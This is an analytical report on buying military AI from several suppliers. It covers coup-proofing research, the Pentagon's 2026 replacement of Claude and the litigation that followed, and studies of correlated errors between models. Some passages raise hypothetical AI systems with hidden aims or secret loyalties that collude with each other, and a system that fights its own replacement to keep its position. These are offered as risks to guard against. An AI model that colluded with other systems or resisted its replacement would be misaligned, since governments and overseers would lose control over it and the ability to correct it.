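Quinlivan found that parallel units could be very good individually because they had better weapons, pay and training, but problems arose when they had to fight alongside the regular army under separate commanders. Iraq's chief of staff said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) compares the armies of North and South Vietnam, and of Iran and Iraq. De Bruin cites it among the works that show coup-proofing can weaken an army in battle. Talmadge traces the damage to rulers who fear their officers and so promote the loyal ones, limit realistic exercises, make commanders wait for permission and discourage them from talking to one another. Iraq's experience suggests that a ruler can reverse some of the damage. When its leaders feared losing the war with Iran in 1987,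 they moved many competent officers and soldiers into the Republican Guard and expanded it, and the guard led the later offensives.

Buying AI from several companies would mainly weaken an army's command and information sharing, and would not require it to promote bad officers or skimp on training. If one company's drones can't access what another's have found, both fleets may miss a target or attack the same one. The army might also have to give half its missions to a worse system to keep the second fleet strong enough to balance the first.

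Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies*, argues that the effect of balancing armed forces on civil conflict depends on how much a ruler fears a coup, because a fearful ruler is reluctant to send the troops who protect him away from the capital. Similarly, a government that trusts only one drone fleet might keep it at home when it is needed elsewhere.

### Why divided forces stay divided

*Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004), by Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier, offers an explanation of why two forces might not remove a ruler together even when both could gain from it. In its model of rulers who rob their own people, one group has to propose a revolt first. The ruler can then buy off the second group, at the first group's expense, before it joins.

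Suppose two provinces each produce 100 a year, and the ruler takes 60 from each. If both revolt, he falls and each keeps its 100. When the first province calls for a revolt, he can seize everything it has and promise the second 110. If the second cares only about this year, it prefers 110 to 100 and stays loyal. The first province expects to lose everything, so it never calls for a revolt, and the ruler never has to pay the bribe.

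The bribe must be larger if the provinces look further ahead. Over two years, the second province would gain 200 from a revolt. If it stays loyal, it gets only 40 in the second year, so the ruler must offer more than 160 in the first. Over three years, he must offer more than 220 in the first year. The two provinces together produce only 200 a year, so he needs money from elsewhere, such as oil. Quinlivan observes that Saudi Arabia and Iraq relied on oil revenue to pay for their parallel forces and to reward loyal groups.

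A ruler may not have to pay anyone if each force is unsure what the other will do. In *Divide and Conquer* (2010), Eric Posner, Kathryn Spier and Adrian Vermeule analyse some of these situations as a "stag hunt", a game in which two players do best by acting together but a player who acts alone does badly. Suppose two generals would each gain 10 from a joint coup, while a general who rose alone would lose 50. Each should rise only if he thinks the other is more than 50/60, or about 83 percent, likely to join him. The ruler may be able to keep both generals below that level of confidence just by preventing them from talking.

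These theories fit companies fairly well. If two suppliers jointly refuse a government's terms, the government can offer the whole contract to whichever gives in first. That protects it from a cartel, but it could also use the same tactic to punish a supplier that objects to an illegal order.

The theories fit AI systems less well. A system with hidden aims may have no use for a bribe, and if it cares about the distant future, even a large bribe may not be enough. Two systems might also be confident of each other's actions without communicating. If they come from the same model, each can expect the other to act as it would, which would remove the doubt that kept the generals from acting together.

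### What a purchasing policy can copy

A government can put each company's weapons under a separate command, with different officers and activation codes, and refuse to let one company update another's software. It has to insist on these arrangements, because five fleets that take orders from one control room amount to one force. Even then, every chain of command may end with the same president. Counterbalancing was designed to keep rulers in office, and De Bruin's book covers traditional military coups, not leaders who try to stay in power illegally. It also focuses on countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has.

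Separate communications are harder to maintain. A contract can require each fleet to run on its own network, but commanders will want the fleets to share information in battle. The Pentagon also wants cloud services that connect with one another, whereas a government that fears two systems will collude has reason to keep them apart.

Buying from several suppliers can do least to influence the motive to resist a coup, which mattered most in De Bruin's cases. A company might well want to stop a rival's coup, since the new rulers could cancel its contracts. But it could use its weapons to do so only if it still controlled them after the sale, which a careful government would not allow because the company could then stage a coup of its own.

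The motive to resist a coup would then have to lie in the AI system itself. A government can ask for weapons that defend the lawful authorities and refuse orders to help a coup, and it can test them, but it can't be sure that a secret loyalty won't override this training. Copying the palace guard's motive would be worse, because guards resist partly to save their own positions. A system that wanted to save its position might fight a coup, but it might also fight the government's attempt to replace it.

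People could supply the motive instead. Soldiers who command a fleet have careers to lose and may have sworn an oath, and some might resist even if their general joined the plot. Forethought notes that even dictators now depend on many people who can refuse to help, and warns that AI could remove this protection. Rifaat's followers could leave his brigades one by one, but copies of a single model are likely to all act the same way, so a fleet without people may resist fully or not at all.

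The finding on new counterweights is also a reason to divide the work among suppliers from the start. If a government arms itself with one company's systems and orders a second fleet from another company years later, a disloyal first system would have a strong reason to act before the second was ready.

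## The Pentagon's replacement of Claude in 2026

In 2026, while fighting a war with Iran, the Pentagon had to replace Claude, the only AI model on its classified networks. No other armed force is publicly known to have removed an AI system it relied on so heavily, so this case is the best available evidence of how long such a switch takes. It also tests what happens to a company's limits on military use once the buyer can turn to competing suppliers.

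### Four contracts and one usable model

In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each won a contract to develop AI agents (systems that carry out a task in several steps) for national security missions. The Pentagon did not specify which missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). There was already some reason to doubt xAI as a supplier. Its owner, Elon Musk, had fallen out with President Trump the month before, and its chatbot, Grok, had produced a series of racist and antisemitic comments after a recent update.

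By February 2026 the four companies were in very different positions:

| Developer | Classified networks | GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In use | Planned, but never added |
| Google | In talks | In use since December 2025 |
| OpenAI | In talks | Planned; added on 31 August 2026 |
| xAI | Agreement signed, not yet in use | Planned; added on 31 August 2026 |

The classified column comes from ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*, which relied on reporting by Axios. Axios's sources doubted that Grok could be an equivalent replacement for Claude.

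When officials opened GenAI.mil to more than 3 million potential users in December 2025, they said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Gemini there, according to Vincent. The dispute with Anthropic ended the plan for Claude, and the other two took almost nine months to arrive. Until then, the Pentagon depended on one developer for its classified work and on another for its main unclassified platform. If Google had fallen out with the government instead, GenAI.mil users would have had no other model on the platform to switch to.

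Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has since called relying on a single model a mistake, regardless of the dispute. He told reporters in September that the Pentagon might just as easily have been relying on a model that had fallen behind its rivals.

### The dispute and the order to leave

Anthropic wanted its contract to include limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that attack people without human input. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that AI could give the government surveillance powers that the law had not caught up with, and that AI was not precise enough to choose targets by itself.

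The Pentagon replied that the law already forbade mass surveillance of Americans and that its own policies already restricted autonomous weapons. It offered to acknowledge those laws and policies in writing, according to CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic rejected the offer, saying the accompanying legal language would have let the military disregard the limits. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic* that emails between Amodei and Michael, which a court later released, suggest they were arguing about these limits, not about whether the Pentagon could have Claude at all.

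The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Amodei refused on Thursday evening, but promised to help with a smooth transition if the Pentagon dropped Claude. On Friday, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave those that relied on it six months to phase it out. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic’s AI*.

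American strikes on Iran began that same weekend, and the military used Claude in them. Much of this use was through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analysing intelligence and choosing targets. Manson and Eastland reported in *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it's deemed firm a supply-chain risk* that, according to people familiar with the operations, Claude had become central to them. The Pentagon was therefore ordering its staff to give up Claude as they were coming to depend on it more.

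Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. Three days later Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed a memo giving commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* lists nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare among the systems affected. Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using Claude in their work for the department.

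Only Davies could grant an exemption. Commanders who wanted one had to show that the work directly supported a critical mission, that there was "no viable alternative", and that they had a plan to manage the risk. The rule in effect tested whether Claude was indispensable for a given task, so the number of exemptions she granted would be a better measure of the Pentagon's dependence than the size of any contract.

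### What users had to replace

Replacing the chatbot was easier than replacing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because staff had used it to write software, some of which depended on it. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), which carried a Reuters investigation, reports that Maven contained many prompts and workflows that developers had created with Claude Code. Someone had to check whether each of these still worked with a different model.

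In some offices, people went back to doing the work by hand. One official said staff were using Microsoft Excel to search large datasets, a task Claude had previously handled. A contractor complained that the department's technical staff had only just got military users comfortable with AI. He also said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Other users were deliberately slow to switch, or prepared to go back to Claude, because they expected the dispute to end.

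Joe Saunders, whose company RunSafe Security works for the government, said it could take 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement system. Michael, however, expected little disruption because the models worked in similar ways, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*. He said in March that the department had deployed OpenAI's model in the previous few weeks and that Gemini would come next.

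The agreements with eight companies followed in May. Some parts of the military wanted to remove Anthropic's products before the Pentagon's deadline. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove them all by 1 September, according to *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese outlet TechNews that retells a Breaking Defense story.

On 10 September Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The original 180-day deadline in Davies's memo had passed on 2 September, so about a tenth of the work was still on Claude after it, perhaps under exemptions.

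The Pentagon seems to have met the later deadline or missed it only slightly. Soon after a court ruling on 25 September, a spokesperson said the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The spokesperson did not say when the last use ended.

Michael was less categorical on 20 November, when CNBC asked him whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied that it wasn't using Claude for war activities, its supply chain or the things Anthropic refused to do. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of another outlet's story, reports the exchange. His answer doesn't rule out other uses, such as testing or office work, although he may have been speaking loosely.

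### How long the switch took

Counting from Trump's order of 27 February gives the following times:

| Stage | Date | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model deployed, though Michael did not say on which networks | March | About a month or less |
| Maven's work moved | "Months" before 10 September | Probably under five months |
| About 90 percent of classified work moved | 10 September | 195 days |
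| Michael's target for the rest | 30 September | 215 days |

Switching therefore took about seven months for all the classified work, and less for Maven, which was probably among the most urgent parts. Seven months is well short of the 12 to 18 months Saunders thought possible, but much longer than a commander could wait in the middle of a campaign.

The seven-month figure also describes a transition in which Claude kept running while the Pentagon moved away from it. If Claude had stopped on the day of the order, the Pentagon would have lost about 108 days' worth of the work being moved, or three and a half months. This estimate assumes that the replacements would have arrived no sooner, and that nine-tenths of the work moved at a steady pace until 10 September and the rest by 30 September. An abrupt loss might have made officials hurry, but it might also have come in the first days of the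 strikes on Iran, when each day mattered most.

The Pentagon also had a head start, because it already had contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and xAI had agreed to work on classified networks before the order. Other developers' models were doing most of Claude's classified work about 14 months after the July 2025 contracts. A government that began with companies it had never dealt with would probably need longer than seven months. One that kept a second model approved and in use might need only days.

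Nobody outside the department can say how much of the work continued after the move. Michael did not explain whether his 90 percent referred to systems, users or tasks. If an office gave up a task because no other model could do it, or went back to Excel, that might have counted as progress because the task no longer ran on Claude. The last 10 percent could also have contained the hardest cases, so moving 90 percent of the systems might have taken much less than 90 percent of the effort.

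Saunders called the cost of replacing Claude substantial but gave no figure. It would include engineers' time, new certification, retraining, and the hours staff lost working with unfamiliar tools. Contractors also had to search their own products for Claude, and the department may never learn what that cost them unless they charge for it later.

### Whether the replacements are good enough

Michael said in September, according to Vincent, that military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. This is hard to reconcile with the complaints in March, when users told Reuters that Claude was better than the alternatives.

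Both accounts could be true, because the models changed in the meantime. A user in September was comparing a recent ChatGPT with whatever version of Claude was still on the network, and the Pentagon had little reason to update a system it was about to remove. Users may therefore have preferred ChatGPT because it was newer. Michael had also led the talks that broke down and was responsible for the replacement, and he offered users' impressions rather than test results.

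An official who spoke to Vincent anonymously had a different experience. The official paid for Claude privately and could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems, but blamed the government platform, GenAI.mil, more than the models on it. The official could not build agents there or connect the AI to an email inbox, and Claude might not have been much more useful under those restrictions. The official was also talking about unclassified work, so the comparison doesn't contradict what Michael said about Maven.

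Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. They also described the military as struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. But the articles they link to for that struggle date from March, when the move had barely begun, so Michael's figures and the spokesperson's statement are better evidence on whether the military has removed Claude. Their doubt about the replacement's quality is harder to answer, because evidence that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude doesn't show that the replacement does the job as well.

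The Pentagon may still want Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and repairing software flaws. In May Michael told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. Seventeen former national security officials later cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos as an example of the harm that excluding Anthropic could do. Having several general-purpose models does not help much if only one developer has a particular skill when it is needed.

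Toh and Mullins also argue that the Pentagon depends on much more than the model. Taxpayers paid for the development of the Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. Maven holds a vast amount of data from sensors, data brokers and the open web, along with the tools that turn this data into recommended targets. The Pentagon replaced the model inside Maven within months but kept Palantir's platform. Replacing Palantir in a dispute would be much harder, because its successor would need all that data and a new platform to hold it.

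Maven had lost a supplier before. Google was the main company on Project Maven, the programme that led to the current system, until it withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir quickly took over Google's contract, and over the following years the Pentagon came to depend on Palantir instead. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to run such systems, especially the data behind them, and accept that this will be expensive and inefficient at first.

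### Choosing a single best model

Moving everything to the best remaining model after the dispute would have saved the Pentagon the cost of approving several, but the best model rarely stays the best for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, counted 17 changes of lead among models between February 2024 and June 2026.

That is one change about every seven weeks. Moving Claude's classified work took seven months, and at that rate the leading model would change about four times in that period. A buyer that always tried to move to the leader would never finish. Even a buyer that chose the best model on the first day would probably no longer have the best one by the time staff were used to it.

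A count of lead changes can exaggerate how much a buyer loses by staying with one supplier. Two developers might swap first place several times while their models remain almost equally good, and a ministry using either would hardly notice. The overall leader may also be worse at the task a particular office needs it for. The count is good evidence against signing a long exclusive contract for the current best model, but it doesn't show that always having the newest leader is worth the money.

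Keeping several models approved works better than moving everything to a new model each time the lead changes. If the new leader is already on the network, an office can start using it the same week. Michael plans to begin with as many models as possible and perhaps narrow the list later, because he expects the models to become more alike as they learn from similar uses. If they do, the Pentagon would lose little quality by dropping some of them. But it would still lose bargaining power and protection against one company's departure, because both depend on having several suppliers, even if their models are alike.

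### What happened to limits on use

Michael said that the eight companies that signed in May supported all lawful uses, the condition Anthropic had refused. OpenAI and Google were among them, but OpenAI said in July 2026 that it had kept limits on what the military could do with its models.

These positions are compatible if the limits mostly restate the law. The Pentagon offered Anthropic wording of that kind in February. A company that accepted it could truthfully say its contract mentioned mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, although the contract might forbid only what the law already forbids. OpenAI's limits may go further, but their strength depends on what happens when OpenAI thinks a use breaks them and the Pentagon thinks it is lawful. If the Pentagon's view prevails, the limits add little to the law in such disputes.

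Restating a policy in a contract gives the company even less protection than restating a law, because the department can rewrite its own rules on autonomous weapons, whereas only Congress can change a statute. If the contract refers to whatever policy is in force, its terms change with the policy, but copying in the policy's text at the time of signing at least gives the company fixed wording to cite.

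Toh and Mullins judge that the Pentagon's agreements since the dispute appear to give it more control over how it uses the models. They link this to the deal for classified work that Google had made by the end of April. In 2018, Google left Project Maven because its employees objected. Competition for Anthropic's place can explain only part of this change in Google's position, since eight years passed between the two decisions.

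Pentagon officials see the replacement as restoring proper order. A senior official told Bloomberg that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses. Michael gave the example of needing Amodei's permission to shoot down a swarm of enemy drones. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or refuse funding, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. On this view, buying from several suppliers protects democracy because it stops one executive from making military policy by threatening to withhold a product the military cannot do without.

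This argument is persuasive about who should have the last word on lawful military operations, but less so about whether a company must sell its product for every such operation. Anthropic declined to supply its own AI for autonomous weapons, but it did not claim a right to stop the Pentagon from building them with another company's AI. A seller's refusal becomes a veto only when there is no other seller, so the better the Pentagon's alternatives are, the less it needs to forbid its suppliers to set terms.

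Critics fear that a buyer with many suppliers can avoid safeguards by choosing whichever company asks for the fewest. Suppose each supplier has a 50 percent chance of refusing a particular use, whatever the others decide. The chance that all of them refuse is then about 6 percent with four suppliers and about 0.4 percent with eight. Buying from several suppliers therefore makes it harder for any one company to block a use, whether the government wants to stop a drone attack or spy on its opponents.

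Refusals by individual companies are therefore a weak protection against abuse when the government has many suppliers. A limit holds only if every capable supplier keeps it, and each has a reason to give it up before the others do. Forethought's proposal that AI systems should refuse illegal orders has the same weakness, because if seven systems refuse, the leader can use an eighth that obeys. A law that bound the government itself would avoid this problem, because it would still apply when the government changed supplier.

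Competition explains only part of what happened in 2026. Besides taking its business elsewhere, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a designation meant for foreign threats, and Hegseth announced a ban on commercial dealings that could have cut the company off from every defence contractor. Amodei maintained that the formal designation applied only to work on Pentagon contracts. Even so, other companies negotiating at the time had reason to wonder how the Pentagon might respond if they refused.

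Losing the contract alone would probably not have frightened a large developer. Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million, while investors valued the company at $380 billion in March and the market valued it at almost $2 trillion when it listed its shares on 19 November. It could afford to lose one customer to keep its limits on use. A ban on military suppliers dealing with the company could drive away many more customers, since much of American industry sells something to the military.

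In *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, Stan (2026) reports that Michael saw the government's power over exports as another way to restrain AI companies. If developers accept the Pentagon's terms because they fear such measures, contracting with more developers would not add independent judgments about which uses are acceptable.

Michael has also broadened his description of the dispute. In November he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out managing battles and developing weapons, far more than the two uses Amodei had named. If he is right about the terms, the Pentagon had a stronger practical reason to look for other suppliers. But his description is hard to reconcile with the military's use of Claude in operations against Iran, through software for choosing targets. There was no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop that use.

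### The court rulings

The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company. She found that its products did not pose a meaningful threat to national security and that the government's action was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The law in that case applied only to suppliers with a bad motive, and Lin found none. She also held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its public position.

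But the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled against Anthropic on 25 September, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Two of the three judges upheld the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. They did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but held that the act doesn't require one, so Hegseth's conclusion only had to be reasonable. The third judge thought the act did require malice and would have ruled for Anthropic, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis.

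According to Steptoe's summary, the majority pointed to two problems: Claude had declined some questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that lives could be lost if the model refused to cooperate during a battle, and the judges found that fear reasonable. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals.

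The judges also accepted that Anthropic could manipulate its software. The government had dropped its claim that the company could alter Claude Gov, the version made for officials, after it was installed. But the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. That reasoning would apply to almost any developer. OpenAI, Google and xAI also train the models they supply, and the Pentagon will want updates from them. They now know that the department could treat them the same way, though the ruling does not oblige it to.

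A second model on the same network would have answered much of the Pentagon's concern. If Claude had refused an order in battle, an officer could have given the order to ChatGPT. The Pentagon could then have kept Claude for the many tasks that nobody disputed, such as searching documents and writing software. Anthropic argued that Hegseth had been wrong to find no reasonable alternative to excluding it immediately, but the court rejected this. The Pentagon's position had some force in March, because it had no second model ready on the classified networks. By October it had several, which weakened the argument for total exclusion.

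The rulings free Anthropic from the broader federal restrictions that Lin struck down, but the Pentagon can still bar Claude from its own systems and from work its contractors do for it. On 13 October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026).

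The 17 former officials supported the request a week later. They had served under both parties and included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence. They argued that no company could promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation. They also objected, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before making the formal determination. Under the law, an agency should first identify a specific threat and consider alternatives.

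On 18 November, the government asked the court to refuse a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

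A victory for Anthropic would remove the ban but would not oblige the Pentagon to buy from the company. In October, Michael ruled out Anthropic's return, so the Pentagon may keep buying from several developers while excluding one whose models its own staff had preferred.

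## Experiments on whether different suppliers' systems fail alike

A second AI model helps only if it works in the cases where the first one fails. How often that happens depends on the models' error correlation, which is how much they tend to fail on the same cases. A ministry could buy two models with excellent records and still get little protection if both fail on the same unusual requests.

### How often two systems fail together

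Suppose two systems sort satellite images for a ministry, and each gets 5 percent of them wrong. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely, both are wrong on 0.25 percent of the images (5 percent of 5 percent). If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on about 2.6 percent, ten times as many.

If p is the share of cases that each system gets wrong, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is their error correlation, the chance that both fail is:

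p² + ρp(1 − p)

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If each system scores 1 on a case it fails and 0 on any other, the covariance of the two systems' scores is the chance that both fail minus p². Dividing this by p(1 − p), the variance of either score, gives the correlation, and rearranging gives the formula.

For the satellite images, the results are:

| Error correlation | Both systems wrong | Chance that B is wrong when A is |
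|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

A small correlation between two systems' failures matters more when both systems are very reliable. If each fails in 1 case in 1,000 and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million cases. With a correlation of 0.1, they fail together about once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often.

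It also matters whether the two systems give the same wrong answer. If one labels a fishing boat a warship and the other labels it an oil rig, the ministry can see that the answers differ and ask a person to look. If both label it a warship, the ministry has no sign of the error.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates N-version programming to 1978. In this method, separate teams each write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the programs and acts on the majority's answer. The method can be very reliable, but only if the programs fail independently.

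Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson suspected that programmers working apart would still make the same mistakes, because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Airbus already used two programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner, with a mechanism that disconnected the system if they disagreed by too much.

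Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all for a simple anti-missile system that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and answered their questions by email to avoid giving hints in conversation. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment. Each got a different set, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

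The researchers then compared each program's results on a million random cases with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the cases. But as many as eight programs failed on the same case, and the researchers rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently at the 99 percent confidence level.

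Knight and Leveson later reported, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that a single program failed in 0.07 percent of cases on average, while a majority in a group of three failed in 0.004 percent. Voting among three programs therefore prevented about 94 percent of failures. But if the programs had failed independently, with the same average failure rate, the majority would have failed roughly 27 times less often. If all the programs were equally reliable, an average correlation of 0.02 to 0.06 between their failures would be enough to explain the gap.

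The programs could fail together even when they contained different faults. Many of the faults behind the joint failures looked unrelated, and some were in completely different parts of the programs. Knight and Leveson traced the connection to what the programs were calculating for the inputs on which they failed together. An inspector who found no matching errors in two programs could therefore have wrongly concluded that they would fail independently.

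Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA professor who championed the method, and several of his former students disputed the experiment. They blamed its result on classroom programmers, poor testing and a casual process, and argued that stricter rules would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs in six languages, only one pair was identical among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

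Knight and Leveson replied that their critics had counted identical faults instead of joint failures, and had never tested whether the programs failed independently. They pointed to a later NASA experiment in which four universities produced 20 programs and ran them on 921,000 cases. The group that analysed the results, which included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

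The NASA figures suggest a much weaker effect. A single program failed in 0.6 percent of cases on average, and a majority of three failed in 0.02 percent, only about twice the rate expected if failures were independent. Both experiments show that separate teams don't guarantee independent failures, but a buyer can't assume the effect will be the same size on a different task.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that systems fail independently when they must be reliable enough for life-critical use. For example, if two systems each fail once in 10,000 cases, independence implies one joint failure in 100 million cases. A ministry that ran a million tests and saw no joint failure couldn't tell whether the true rate was one in 100 million or one in 10 million.

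### Wrong answers that language models share

Researchers compare language models' answers because they can't search the models for a faulty line of code. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used three sets of answers. The largest covers 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another covers 71 models and 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard that includes many commercial models. For the third, the researchers had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions in 1,800 pairings.

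Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Helm's questions have three wrong answers each, so two models picking among them at random would match a third of the time, but the actual models matched 60 percent of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, random picks would match 12.7 percent of the time, and the models matched 42 percent of the time.

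If two models are both wrong on the same 10 percent of a ministry's questions, and their wrong answers match at the Helm rate, they give the same wrong answer to 6 percent of the questions. Comparing their answers reveals a problem only on the 4 percent where their wrong answers differ.

Some pairs of models were far more alike than average. A Google model and one from Writer, a different company, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the Helm questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A buyer using both would almost never have caught these shared errors by comparing the models' answers.

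The researchers then looked for features that predicted agreement. On the Hugging Face questions, models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often than models from different companies, and models with the same base architecture agreed 7.6 points more often. On Helm, models from the same company agreed only 2.2 points more often. For the résumé ratings, the effect was too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

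On HELM, the accuracy of two models was a much better predictor of matching errors than whether the same company made both. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their errors matched about 13.5 percentage points more often. Mistakes in the answer key might explain part of this, because when the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same error.

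Better models can still be the better purchase even if they agree more often when they are wrong. Suppose a ministry has two models that are both wrong on 10 percent of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those. It replaces them with two that are both wrong on 4 percent and give the same wrong answer on 74 percent of those. The ministry now gets the same wrong answer twice on about 3 percent of questions instead of 6, but comparing answers catches only 26 percent of the joint mistakes, down from 40 percent.

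Shared errors affect proposals to have one developer's system monitor another's. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It often overrated models from its own company even more. A checker from another developer therefore seems better than one from the same developer, but it will still miss some errors.

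The researchers also simulated a job market in which every firm has the same job to fill and interviews the top quarter of the applicants it ranks. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model instead, about 20 percent got none.

This result shows that models rank people alike, but the ranking may still be correct. If twenty firms judged every applicant perfectly, they would all interview the same 25 percent and reject the other 75 percent. To learn how many people are rejected because of shared errors, a researcher would need to know which of the rejected applicants deserved an interview.

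### Shared forecasts, omissions and choices

Governments also ask AI for judgments about the future, which can't yet be checked. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, May 2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The outcomes were all known by the time of the study. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and Spiro concluded that the three function as "a single oracle with noise".

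The way Spiro measured errors accounts for much of the size of these figures. The error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose two people forecast the same events by independently picking random numbers between 0 and 1. If half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.75, because both people's forecasts tend to be too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't.

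The three models' average correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that they share mistaken beliefs. A buyer also can't use it in the formula for joint failure, which needs a count of cases where each system did or didn't fail. Spiro compares it with figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those come from earlier research. A fair comparison would need people's errors on the same questions, calculated in the same way.

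Spiro also found that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. A ministry that averaged their forecasts would keep this bias, although it might reduce mistakes that only one model made. The models were fairly old by 2026, and some may have seen the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27 percent of the questions as likely affected, but leaving them out hardly changed the correlations.

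*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found a similar shared bias in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The researchers asked each model the same ten yes-or-no questions about 300 writing systems. All four models departed from the expected answers in nearly the same directions and by nearly the same amounts, which the study links to the web text the models learn from.

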